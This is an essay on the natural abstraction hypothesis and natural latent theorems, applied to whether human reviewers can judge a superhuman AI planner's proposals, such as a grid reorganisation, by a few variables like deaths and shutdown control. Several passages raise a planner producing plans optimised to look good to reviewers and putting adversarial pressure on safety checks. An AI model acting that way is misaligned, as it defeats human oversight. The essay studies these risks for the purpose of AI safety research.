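# Natural abstractions as grounds for trusting coarse models of plan consequences

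## Judging a superhuman planner's proposals by a few large-scale variables

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world allows compact summaries, such as the position of a chair or the temperature of a room, and that very different learners, human or artificial, come to use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), has developed the idea in online posts since 2020. His main concern was whether an AI system would share the concepts in which people state their values. The hypothesis also bears on whether people can judge the plans of a system that understands the world better than they do.

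The planner is the AI system that proposes a plan, and it predicts the world better than anyone who checks its work. The reviewer is the person or group who decides, using whatever tools they trust, whether the plan may go ahead. In an essay on his open agency model, Eric Drexler recommends keeping such roles separate. People who build factories or develop drugs already separate planning from decision, execution and auditing, and Drexler considers the gains from merging these into "a single opaque process" illusory. His model leaves open which systems fill the roles, so separating them does not require the planner to be more competent than the reviewer, but review becomes harder when it is. *Safeguarded AI*, the page of a £59 million programme at the British research funding agency ARIA, says that AI agents now write software far faster than human engineers, while the ability to verify that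 software has not kept up. ARIA expects the same gap to become pressing in science, engineering and decision making.

When ARIA (2024) launched the programme, it named balancing electricity grids as a task in which a "gatekeeper" AI might keep other AI agents within agreed limits. Suppose a planner proposes to reorganise a country's grid by retiring some power stations, building new lines, changing what households pay from hour to hour and having new software balance supply and demand. The plan rests on more simulations and equipment choices than any team could read in a lifetime, so the reviewer instead asks how many people will die because of it, who will gain or lose wealth, and who will be able to switch the system off. Details such as the location of a transformer matter only if they change one of those answers.

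A reviewer who wants to know how many deaths a plan will cause can read the planner's own predictions or make an estimate with a simpler model. The predictions help only if the planner and reviewer mean the same thing by "death", while the simpler model has to get the number right. Two parties can agree exactly on what counts as a death and still differ tenfold on how many the plan will cause. The natural abstraction hypothesis bears most directly on whether the planner and reviewer share the same concept of death.

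### What a coarse model keeps

A world model is whatever a system uses to predict what it will observe and what follows from actions, such as a set of equations, a neural network or a person's sense of how things usually go. A coarse model keeps a few large-scale variables and drops the detail beneath them. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a computer chip. One could in principle describe the chip by the motion of every electron in it, but tracking the voltages at various points usually predicts the computer's large-scale behaviour almost as well. One can simplify further by ignoring the exact voltages and treating the chip as an idealised logical circuit. Such a summary occasionally leaks, meaning that some neglected detail turns out to matter, but this is rare with a good summary.

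Many of the variables in a coarse model are latent variables, which nobody observes directly but which explain what people do observe. For example, an economist infers the wealth of a province from prices, wages and tax receipts.

Some latent variables are easy to infer because they are redundant, meaning that one can recover them from any of several separate parts of the world. Wentworth (2022), in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, explains this with a spinning gear. Averaging the velocities of the atoms in any small patch of the metal largely cancels their random jiggling. Dividing the average speed *v* around the axle by the patch's distance *r* from it gives the gear's rate of rotation, ω = *v*/*r*, and every other patch gives nearly the same figure. But nobody could reconstruct the motion of a single atom from measurements on the far side of the gear. A patch of *n* atoms has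 3*n* components of velocity, but according to Wentworth's *Anatomy of a Gear*, only the rotation speed gives any information about atoms far away.

A power grid is closely analogous to the gear. When the generators in an alternating-current network turn in step, the frequency is nearly the same at every wall socket. Anyone with a cheap meter can measure it at a socket in the capital, but they can't tell from that socket whether a particular kettle in a distant village is on.

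Redundancy depends on accurate copying. Wentworth imagines a coin toss and a slip of paper that records it. Someone can erase either the coin's value or the slip and restore it from the other, as often as they like. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each round of erasing and restoring has roughly a 20 per cent chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it remains.

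Most information about the world is lost as it travels. The 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* gives the example of billiard balls that bounce without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction, so an initial error of a nanometre soon ruins any forecast of where the balls are, though their number and total energy remain predictable. In Wentworth's general picture, things interact only with their neighbours and noise enters at every link in the chain, so very little information travels far. Any information that does travel far must have left traces all along the way.

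### A hypothesis in two parts

The application of natural abstractions to AI dates from *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020), which started from an observation about neural networks trained only to predict their data. Many of them contain a simple internal signal for "tree", such as one neuron or one direction in the joint activity of a few neurons, although nobody trained them to have it. Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction. The concept keeps the information that is relevant far from the tree and drops the bark's pattern and each cell's position. A simulation of every molecule would not need the concept, but a system with limited capacity cannot handle that much detail and does better with the summary.

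A year later, Wentworth (2021) named the idea and set out a plan for testing it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which split it into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information relevant far away. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries. Wentworth called the hypothesis empirical but said the tools to test it did not yet exist. Part of its appeal came from how children learn words. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth estimates that learning to recognise apples in one-megabyte images by brute force would take about 2 to the power of a million examples. Children need only one or two, which suggests that they already have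 some notion of which things are worth a word.

Chan, Lang and Jenner found that discussions of the hypothesis often conflated two claims. The first, which they call the Universality Hypothesis, is that natural abstractions exist, in the sense that many cognitive systems learn similar ones. The second, the Redundant Information Hypothesis, is that natural abstractions have a specific mathematical form, as functions of redundant or conserved information. Either could be false while the other is true. Learners might converge on the same concepts for reasons unrelated to redundancy, or information about a variable might be present in many places while different learners divide it up differently.

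Universality allows one system to track the gear's rotation ω and another its temperature *T*, as long as both draw on the same small stock of variables. It includes the claim that people and machine-learning models both draw on this stock. It also includes the claim that the stock consists of roughly discrete items, so learners do not track only a mixture *a*ω + *bT*, with arbitrary numbers *a* and *b*. Redundancy cannot rule out the mixture, since one can read it from any patch as easily as ω. For this reason Chan, Lang and Jenner report only that every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, not the converse.

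Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full-time. Wentworth and David Lorell have recast the mathematics around variables they call natural latents, which account for what the parts of a system have in common and can be inferred from each part.

### The five steps

This hypothesis alone is not enough to justify approving the grid plan. The argument for approval has five steps, and any of them could fail even if the others hold.

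1. Recording: the world stores deaths, wealth and control in many separate places, as the gear stores its rotation.
2. Tracking: any model that predicts the world accurately enough must determine these variables, because it would otherwise go wrong about the many places that record them.
3. Matching: the quantity in the planner's model is the reviewer's variable and not a near relative, so that "deaths" does not turn out to mean "deaths that hospitals report".
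4. Forecasting: a coarse model predicts the variable well enough under the plan, which is an intervention (an action that changes the system, as opposed to merely observing it).
5. Selection: all this remains true of the plan on the reviewer's desk, which the planner picked out of a great many.

Wentworth has asserted the recording step for concepts in general, saying in the AXRP interview that the things people care about tend to be abstractions. Wentworth suggests measuring an AI system's impact in those terms, since nobody cares about changes in how air molecules move. The interview's examples are mostly physical objects, such as windows, trees and a water bottle whose position takes six numbers to describe. The grid argument depends on the claim also holding for deaths, wealth and control over an off switch. Control in particular is more like a fact about what would happen if somebody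 pressed a button than like a physical object.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that any model of the real world with high enough general predictive power will contain a model of human values, because it has to predict the people who hold those values. By the same reasoning, such a model will also track deaths, because predicting people includes predicting when they die.

That post also explains why tracking is not enough for matching. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but someone would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules are trees. Wentworth calls this specification the embedding and considers finding it the hard part. The matching step is the hope that the embedding is simple and picks out the human concept. For human values, Wentworth put the chance of a simple embedding at about 70 per cent across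 a broad class of systems that learn by prediction. Deaths and wealth are things that people's values are about, not the values themselves, so this estimate applies to the grid only indirectly. In the interview, Wentworth adds that the variables in a world model need not correspond to anything in the world, and that the natural abstraction hypothesis would give a reason to expect that some do.

The closest claim about forecasting is Wentworth's in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that in every domain of science, controlling a relatively small handful of variables is enough to predict a system's behaviour reliably. He generalises from the example of a sled on a slope, whose speed could conceivably depend on billions of things, from its weight to the phase of the moon, but in practice depends on about a dozen. The grid argument requires the more specific claim that a handful of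 variables is enough to predict the behaviour of a whole society under a plan nobody has tried, and that the reviewer knows which variables those are.

The argument needs the selection step but does not establish it. *Alignment By Default* contains a relevant warning about a different setting, in which people try out AI systems and keep the ones that seem to do what they want. Wentworth expects the main failure there to be systems optimised to look as if they work. A planner that searches for plans a reviewer will approve may similarly find plans optimised to look good to the reviewer.

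### davidad's sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple (davidad), who later directed ARIA's programme, comes closest in the open agency literature to stating the whole argument. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) proposes separating three activities: learning a world model and eliciting what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Before any policy takes effect, stakeholders would receive reports on what it would do and on where the world is heading without it, and would decide collectively. The plan rests on several explicit hypotheses, two of which concern what a reviewer needs to know.

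The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that it is feasible to train a purely predictive world model that captures enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the period of acute risk from AI. A group of people would also fully understand the model, in the way people understand existing science. The model would use sets of probability distributions instead of a single distribution, so that it could represent ignorance as well as chance. This hypothesis is a forecasting claim, and davidad calls it the more speculative hypothesis because earlier systems that learned their own world models did not learn them in a form meant for people to read.

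The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis supplies the small set of variables. It says that there exists "a human-understandable set of features of finite trajectories" in such a model, a trajectory being a course of events over a limited time. Each feature *f* assigns a trajectory a number no greater than zero. The hypothesis then makes two claims:

- If every feature is near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable, that is, that humanity avoids extinction or a comparable disaster.
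- It is feasible, with high probability and with technology within the reach of science, to hold every feature at zero.

For the grid, one feature might be the negative of the number of deaths the plan causes, and another might fall below zero as the present operators lose the power to shut the system down. A plan that kept all such features near zero could still be wasteful or ugly, because the features have to be sufficient for safety but need not capture everything people value. As a simplification, davidad adds in a footnote that for an initial period, while the system builds infrastructure, only the difference made by its own actions would count. Deaths in blackouts that would have happened anyway would not count against it.

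davidad points to work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on formalising boundaries, the divisions between a living thing or an organisation and its surroundings, and finds it plausible that some natural abstraction of this kind would serve as the safety property. A boundary feature would register deaths from violence or a pandemic, whose causes enter a person from outside. It would miss deaths from cancer, so it would not be enough for the reviewer of the grid plan, who wants to know about all deaths. davidad also hopes that natural abstractions will make formal descriptions of what people want "shockingly compact", and so short enough for people to check.

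The architecture's planner works against a model that people already understand, so nobody has to translate the planner's private concepts, as a reviewer of a finished plan from an opaque system would. The question is instead whether a model of that kind can be accurate enough. davidad expected any false hypotheses to be exposed before deployment. According to a March 2024 note at the top of the post, the ARIA programme's thesis has made the draft largely outdated. The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had advanced so fast that the agency would stop investing in specialised ones and broaden its modelling and verification tools instead.

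For selection, davidad relies on worst-case checking. A policy passes only if it meets the requirements across the whole set of models. One reader, commenting on the post, summarised the hope that for any harmful policy, at least one model in the set would show the harm at the level people can see. The same reader listed an obvious difficulty, which is that whatever can find a policy that passes also puts "adversarial pressure" on the test.

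## What the theorems prove about variables that two models share

In the children's game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and by the end the words have usually turned into nonsense. The last player may still know roughly how long the message was, because players pass on the length more reliably than the words. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth treats the physical world as a very long game of Telephone. The heat of a toaster, for example, reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air. If the air cools predictably with distance, one can correct for the cooling and lose no information. Only unpredictable disturbances, such as small draughts, destroy information about the toaster.

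Call the original message *M*₀ and the message after *n* steps *M*ₙ. Their mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each player hears only the player before, so a step can lose information about *M*₀ but can never add any. The mutual information therefore never rises, and because it cannot go below zero, it must approach a limit. Once it is close to that limit, each further step loses almost nothing. In the long run, information about the original message has either disappeared or passes from step to step almost perfectly.

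Let *f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) be the best possible forecast of the original message from *M*ₙ, expressed as a set of probabilities. If transmission is perfect, no information is lost between one message and the next, so their forecasts must agree and *f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) = *f*ₙ₊₁(*M*ₙ₊₁) with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. Billiard balls that bounce without losing energy obey two such constraints, because their number and total energy never change.

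Making many copies can preserve information even when every copy is inaccurate. Wentworth imagines someone who cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old one, with a random error of typical size σ in each, then throws the old one away and repeats the process with each new piece. The typical error in any single string grows to √*n* σ after *n* rounds, or 5σ after 25 rounds. But the average length of all the strings in a round has a typical error of only √(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) σ, which is always below σ. The average hardly changes from one late round to the next, so it carries the information that no single string does.

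Leon Lang commented on the post that the mathematics seemed close to a tautology, since it amounts to saying that information cannot keep being lost for ever. Lang also noted that the theorem is about predicting one fixed origin from places further and further away, but Wentworth wants summaries of nearby things that help to predict anything far away. Chan, Lang and Jenner later proved a precise version of the theorem. They also sketched, but did not prove, an argument that the surviving information should be redundant. If the layers of the chain do not overlap, erasing one variable and restoring it from the others disturbs at most one layer, and the rest still hold the information. The telephone theorem is a good reason to look for variables that many parts of the world record, but a result about two models of the same world needs a different set-up.

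### Two agents who make the same predictions

Two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have completely different internal structures, a problem made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that limit this freedom. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models give the same probability to every combination of two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which might be the states of two distant parts of a machine. Each agent uses their own latent variables to explain how the observables are related, and these variables may differ. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers. The guarantee must hold for any latent Bob uses that fully explains how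 *X*₁ and *X*₂ are related.

The answer depends on three definitions:

- A latent Λ is a mediator if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known, so that P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ). The bias of a loaded die is a mediator between rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about later rolls from earlier ones.
- A variable *R* is a redund if each observable alone determines it, so that *R* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). The approximate version requires H(*R* | *X*ᵢ) ≤ ε for each *i*, where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits. (A fair coin toss has one bit.) The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is a redund over small patches of the frame.
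- A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund over the same observables.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, a chunk provides almost no further information about distant chunks.

*A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a mixed bed of flowers, in which the sunflowers are yellow and over 1.5 metres tall and the tulips are red and under 1 metre. Height and colour are correlated across the whole bed, but among the tulips alone, height doesn't help predict the exact shade. Species is therefore a mediator between height and colour. It is also a redund, because either height or colour is enough to identify the species. If Bob sorts the same plants into "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different cut-offs for height and colour, and predicts the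 data about as well as Alice, then his snarks must be roughly the same plants as her tulips.

### Why a mediator determines every redund

The paper's central result, Theorem 1, is that if Λ is a mediator and *R* is a redund over the same observables, then Λ determines *R*. This is because Λ must account for everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, which includes *R*.

With two observables and no approximation, the proof takes only a few lines. Fix any value of Λ. Then *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. They are also always equal, since both are *R*. Let *p* be the probability, given Λ, that *R* takes some particular value *a*. Then *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) each equal *a* with probability *p*, so by independence both equal *a* with probability *p*². But because they are always equal, this probability is also *p*. So *p* = *p*², and *p* must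 be 0 or 1. This holds for every value *a*, so once Λ is fixed, *R* can take only one value.

Real variables satisfy the conditions only approximately, so it matters how the errors add up. Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof. For two observables, the result is

H(*R* | Λ) ≤ I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + H(*R* | *X*₁) + H(*R* | *X*₂).

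The first term on the right is the mutual information between *X*₁ and *X*₂ given Λ, and it is zero when Λ is an exact mediator. The other two terms measure how much uncertainty about *R* remains when only one of the observables is known.

The inequality follows from splitting the uncertainty about *R* that remains after learning Λ into the part that *X*₁ would remove and the part it would leave. The part it would leave is at most H(*R* | *X*₁). The part it would remove is the information that *X*₁ and *R* share beyond Λ. That information can exceed what *X*₁ and *X*₂ share beyond Λ by at most H(*R* | *X*₂), which is small because *X*₂ nearly determines *R*.

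If *h* bits of uncertainty about *R* remain, the best guess at *R* from Λ is right with probability at least 2⁻ʰ. The guess is therefore right at least 93 per cent of the time if a tenth of a bit remains, but the guarantee falls to one time in eight if three bits remain.

### Two thousand coin flips

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias, the long-run share of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is in effect whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

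The two batches of flips are *X*₁ and *X*₂. The coin's bias is an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. *R* is the median of the first batch, so the first batch determines it exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, unless the coin is close to fair, so knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about *R*.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The second batch therefore predicts the first poorly only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In that range the median is about equally likely to take either value, which is about one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits.

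The paper's general bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. The inequality above, which includes the two redundancy errors separately, lowers this to 0.058 bits. Before any flips, Carol's uncertainty about the median is about one bit. Even under the looser bound, someone who knew only the bias could guess the median correctly at least 92 per cent of the time.

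The example's two large batches help because a single flip reveals little about the bias and the paper's error bound grows with the number of observables. For a die rolled 1,000 times, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

### When Alice can be sure of a translation

A natural latent is a redund, so by Theorem 1 every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every other redund and is the largest redund. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other and contain the same information. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the example of a die rolled in two batches of 1,000. The die's bias is the smallest summary of everything that one batch reveals about the other. It is also the most information that one can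 work out from either batch alone.

Alice has her guarantee if her latent is natural, because every mediator determines a natural latent and Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice's latent is a mediator, it has to be natural for the guarantee to hold. Bob can use any mediator, and *X*₁ is trivially one, because someone who already knows *X*₁ has nothing more to learn about it from *X*₂. If Bob uses *X*₁ as his latent, *X*₁ has to determine Alice's latent. He could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ has to determine it too. These two requirements are the definition of a redund.

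This argument for redundancy does not assume that Alice's own latent is a mediator. If she cares about a variable that explains only part of what *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, she can still be sure that Bob's latent determines it, as long as her variable is a redund. This case matters most to a reviewer who wants to know one number.

Natural latents do not always exist. In the exact case, one exists only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ obey a deterministic constraint *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) and are independent given that shared value. This is the same kind of constraint that carries information in the telephone theorem. If a system keeps some features fixed over a long period and thoroughly scrambles others, the fixed features are approximately a natural latent between its initial and final states.

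An earlier definition of natural latents allowed them to be partly random. It required only that, once one observable is known, the other adds no information about the latent. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever such a latent exists, so does one that the observables determine, with errors at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In *Redux* (2026), Lorell proved the result with the help of AI models and the proof checker Lean, but with a factor of 1,771, which contributors have since reduced to 96. With a factor of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits for the random latent could still become almost a whole bit for the determined one, though numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about two.

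The other extension is Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) compares with Wentworth and Lorell's. A condensation has a separate latent for each group of observables that share something, instead of one latent for all of them. In the ideal case, each latent in one agent's model is a function of the corresponding latent in the other's model and the latents for larger groups that contain the same observables. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. With the more general theorem, a reviewer could narrow down which part of a planner's model contains the information.

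### A town's annual deaths

In a town of 50,000 people in the country whose grid the planner wants to reorganise, about 500 people die each year. A civil register lists every reported death, and a survey asks each household whether any member died during the year. Let *X*₁ be the register's contents, *X*₂ the survey answers and *R* the number of deaths to the nearest hundred. If both sources are good, *R* is approximately a redund, because one can work it out from either.

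The total is not a natural latent, because it falls far short of being a mediator. Someone who knows only that about 500 people died can still learn a great deal about the survey from the register, such as which households will report a death and how old the person was. But Theorem 1 requires only that the reviewer's variable be a redund. The planner's latents have to be a mediator, so they must account for everything the register and the survey have in common, including who died and where they lived. A planner that simulated every resident's life might come close, leaving only unrelated mistakes such as a clerk's typing error and a respondent's lapse of memory.

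If the planner's latents account for all this, they determine the number of deaths. Suppose the register leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about *R*, the survey leaves 0.2 bits, and the latents fail to explain 0.1 bits of what the two records share. Then knowing the latents leaves at most 0.32 bits of uncertainty about *R*, and the best guess from them is right at least 80 per cent of the time. The requirement on the planner is demanding, because a single unusual surname that appears in both records but not in the latents could add ten bits to the bound and make it useless.

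It is enough that the planner's own model predicts that the register and the survey will give the same death toll, and that the reviewer has a rule for reading the toll from each. The reviewer doesn't need a rival model of the town. This supports the tracking step of the argument, because a planner that predicts both records and fully explains why they agree must have latents that determine the death toll.

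However, the latents determine the figure that both records give, which may differ from the true one. If families hide certain deaths from both the registrar and the interviewer, the two sources will agree on a number that is too low, and the theorem will apply to that number.

The theorem also guarantees only that a function from the planner's latents to the death count exists, and that function may be hard to find and compute. A planner could keep an encrypted copy of the register as its latent. The copy would contain the same information as *X*₁, so it would be a mediator and would determine the count, but nobody without the key could read it. In a less contrived case, the planner might follow each resident from day to day and never add up the deaths. The reviewer would then face Wentworth's embedding problem and have to specify which simulated events are deaths.

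Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect many systems to represent natural latents internally. A system that has to predict some observables from others through a narrow channel benefits from the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input benefits from the largest redund. Both reasons apply to natural latents, but the town's death count is only a redund. The natural latent in this example, if there is one, would be closer to a list of the dead. Counting the names would give the total, but the planner need not have counted them.

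The theorem also doesn't show whether the planner's forecast is right. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be next year's register and survey, assuming that the grid plan goes ahead. The planner's model implies a definite number of deaths for each setting of its latents, but the probabilities it gives those settings may be badly wrong. If the planner underestimates how often the new software will cut off heating in a cold spell, it will expect too few deaths, even though its latents determine the death count. Assuming that the reviewer's model agrees with the planner's about next year's records would not help, because both models can make the same mistake. If the planner's forecast were accurate, that assumption would mean that the reviewer could already predict the death toll as well as the planner.

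## Where the theorems stop short

Theorem 1 guarantees that a planner's latents determine a town's death count, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to what they observe, that they divide it into the same parts, and that each agent's latents fully explain how the parts are related. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the latents contain the information, and a reviewer needs it in a form that people can use.

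### Models that nearly agree

A superhuman planner will not make the same predictions as its reviewer, since the reason to use the planner is that it predicts better. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by counterexample that two models can make nearly the same predictions without having nearly the same natural latents.

A communication channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. If it works, the output equals the input. If it is broken, the output is random and unrelated to the input. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion, to the channel being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to its working.

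For Alice, the input string is very nearly a natural latent. It explains everything that the two ends share, and she can read it from either end with an error of about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends share almost nothing, so an empty latent is natural to within the same error. Alice's latent contains a million more bits of information about the channel than Bob's.

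Wentworth and Lorell usually measure the gap between two models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of bits of evidence that data from one model would provide against the other. In this example, the divergence is only about 50 bits in either direction. More generally, for an *n*-bit channel and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᵐ, the divergence is about *m* bits, the errors are about *n*/2ᵐ and the latents differ by *n* bits. If *n* = 2^(*m*/2), then as *m* grows, the errors shrink toward zero while the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence.

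Several commenters doubted that this was a defect. One imagined a short paper on an experiment that decides between two theories of how the brain works. A neuroscientist could learn the result from the abstract, in far fewer bits than it takes to describe a brain, and would be right to reorganise their concepts around the winning theory. The same commenter added that Alice and Bob believe very different things about the world, and that two systems trained on similar data may never differ in this way. These replies defend the definition of a natural latent, but they do little to reassure the reviewer, because a planner that has learned something decisive may have switched to different concepts.

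The counterexample does not affect the death count as long as the planner's own model predicts that the register and the survey will agree, because Theorem 1 then needs only that model. But a reviewer who finds that the two records share a number in their own model cannot assume that they also do in the planner's. If the planner has learned, for example, that the survey's interviewers stopped visiting homes and now invent the answers, the two records will be unrelated in its model, and its latents need not determine the number.

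A commenter on the 2025 paper suggested having an AI system learn about observables that it and people initially agreed on, then working out the variable people care about from the system's latents. Either Wentworth or Lorell replied that the theorems are not robust to approximate agreement about the observables, but that there are partial ways around this. The commenter also noted that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining.

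One can recover part of what was lost by using a latent constructed by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the contents of Alice's and Bob's redrawn latents still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits, on average, on what any given value of the latent would imply about the channel. A July 2024 addition to the post extends this result to any pair of models, with a bound that worsens as the number of observables grows.

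*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) considers a weighted average of several models, in which model *k* has weight αₖ, and a latent that is natural under the average to within an error ε. If small changes in the weights leave that error unchanged, the latent is also approximately natural under every model in the average. For redundancy, the error under model *k* is at most ε/αₖ. One reader gave the example of a trading firm that averages several models of share prices, one of which outputs random numbers. A latent that was natural under the average would not stay natural to within the same error if the weight of the random model changed.

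The theorem's bound divides by αₖ, so it is useful only for possibilities that carry reasonable weight. In the channel example, ε is a million times 2⁻⁵⁰ and the smaller weight is 2⁻⁵⁰, so the bound is a million bits and guarantees nothing.

### Latents that are partly random

People can estimate many explanatory variables from data but can't determine them exactly. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave the example of a room whose temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the person's skin by looking at the mirror, and someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent because nobody can read its exact value from the mirror. A deterministic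 one, the kind that Theorem 1 uses, would be closer to whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. This works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

A town's underlying death rate relates to its death counts in two successive years in much the same way. With about 500 deaths a year, chance moves each count by about √500, or 22, so a single year's count gives the rate only to within 4 or 5 per cent. A reviewer who asks what risk a plan imposes is asking about the rate.

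Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. In their August 2025 proof, they first replaced the latent with a copy drawn at random using only one of the observables. They then considered latents for which reducing one error would increase another, and merged any latent values that gave the same predictions.

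The redrawing step relied on a lemma from their *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) that redrawing increases the redundancy error at most ninefold. To prove the lemma, they shrank all the errors by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time, then used an approximation they assumed was accurate whenever the errors are small. Gillen and Harwood noticed that the approximation requires the ratio of two probabilities to be close to one, and shrinking the errors does not ensure this. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 0.2*z* and another gives it 0.8*z*, the difference shrinks with *z*, but the ratio stays at four.

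Gillen and Harwood also had counterexamples to the lemma itself, and in further work with Lorell they found cases in which the error grows without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and attributed them to numerical error. While investigating, they wrote that they were over 80 per cent confident that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) repaired the lemma that October by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. The KL divergence weights outcomes by their probability under one model, so it can be small even when the other model gives a high probability to an outcome that is very rare under the first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two, so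 it counts such outcomes whichever model they are rare under. Under this measure, each error after redrawing the latent is at most five times the sum of the original errors. The repair covered only the lemma, not the whole proof, and Lorell was unsure whether the rest of the theory should switch to the new measure.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) searched for counterexamples to the full claim. In the worst case they found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Lorell proved the claim later in 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The constant in it is now known to be between about 1.95 and 96, and a contributor has extended the result to any number of observables.

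The claim that restricting Theorem 1 to deterministic latents sacrificed no generality depended on the disputed proof, but the theorem itself never did. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* also proves a version for stochastic latents, which needs the extra assumption that the two agents' latents are independent given all the observables. Its conclusion is also weaker, since Bob's latent captures everything that the observables reveal about Alice's latent but need not fix its value. The number of deaths in the register is deterministic, so the dispute did not affect that example. The death rate is now guaranteed to have a deterministic stand-in, but with a factor of 96 it could be a poor one.

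### The cost of noise

Noise limits how natural any latent can be. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) gives an example in which Alice has a fair random bit and Bob has a copy of it, except that one time in a hundred a fresh random bit replaces his copy. Their bits still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but constants are the only values both can compute with certainty from their own bits. The Gács–Körner common information, a 1973 measure that counts only such certain agreement, falls from one bit to zero.

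Noise does little damage to an approximate redund, since knowing Bob's bit leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. It does more damage to a latent that has to explain everything the two sides share. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how much for two measurements that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. If a latent explains the whole correlation, at least one measurement must lack ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits of information about the latent that the other would supply. This shortfall approaches half a bit as the measurements become more alike, but drops to zero when they are identical.

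To see where the half bit comes from, suppose Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. This gives her half a bit of information, however long the two runs are. Tolerating a little unexplained agreement can reduce the larger of the two kinds of error to about a fifth of a bit, but no further when the measurements are nearly identical.

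These lower bounds apply to natural latents. They matter to a reviewer who wants to share the planner's whole concept of something, such as blackout risk, but much less to one who wants a count that appears in two records.

### Who chooses the parts

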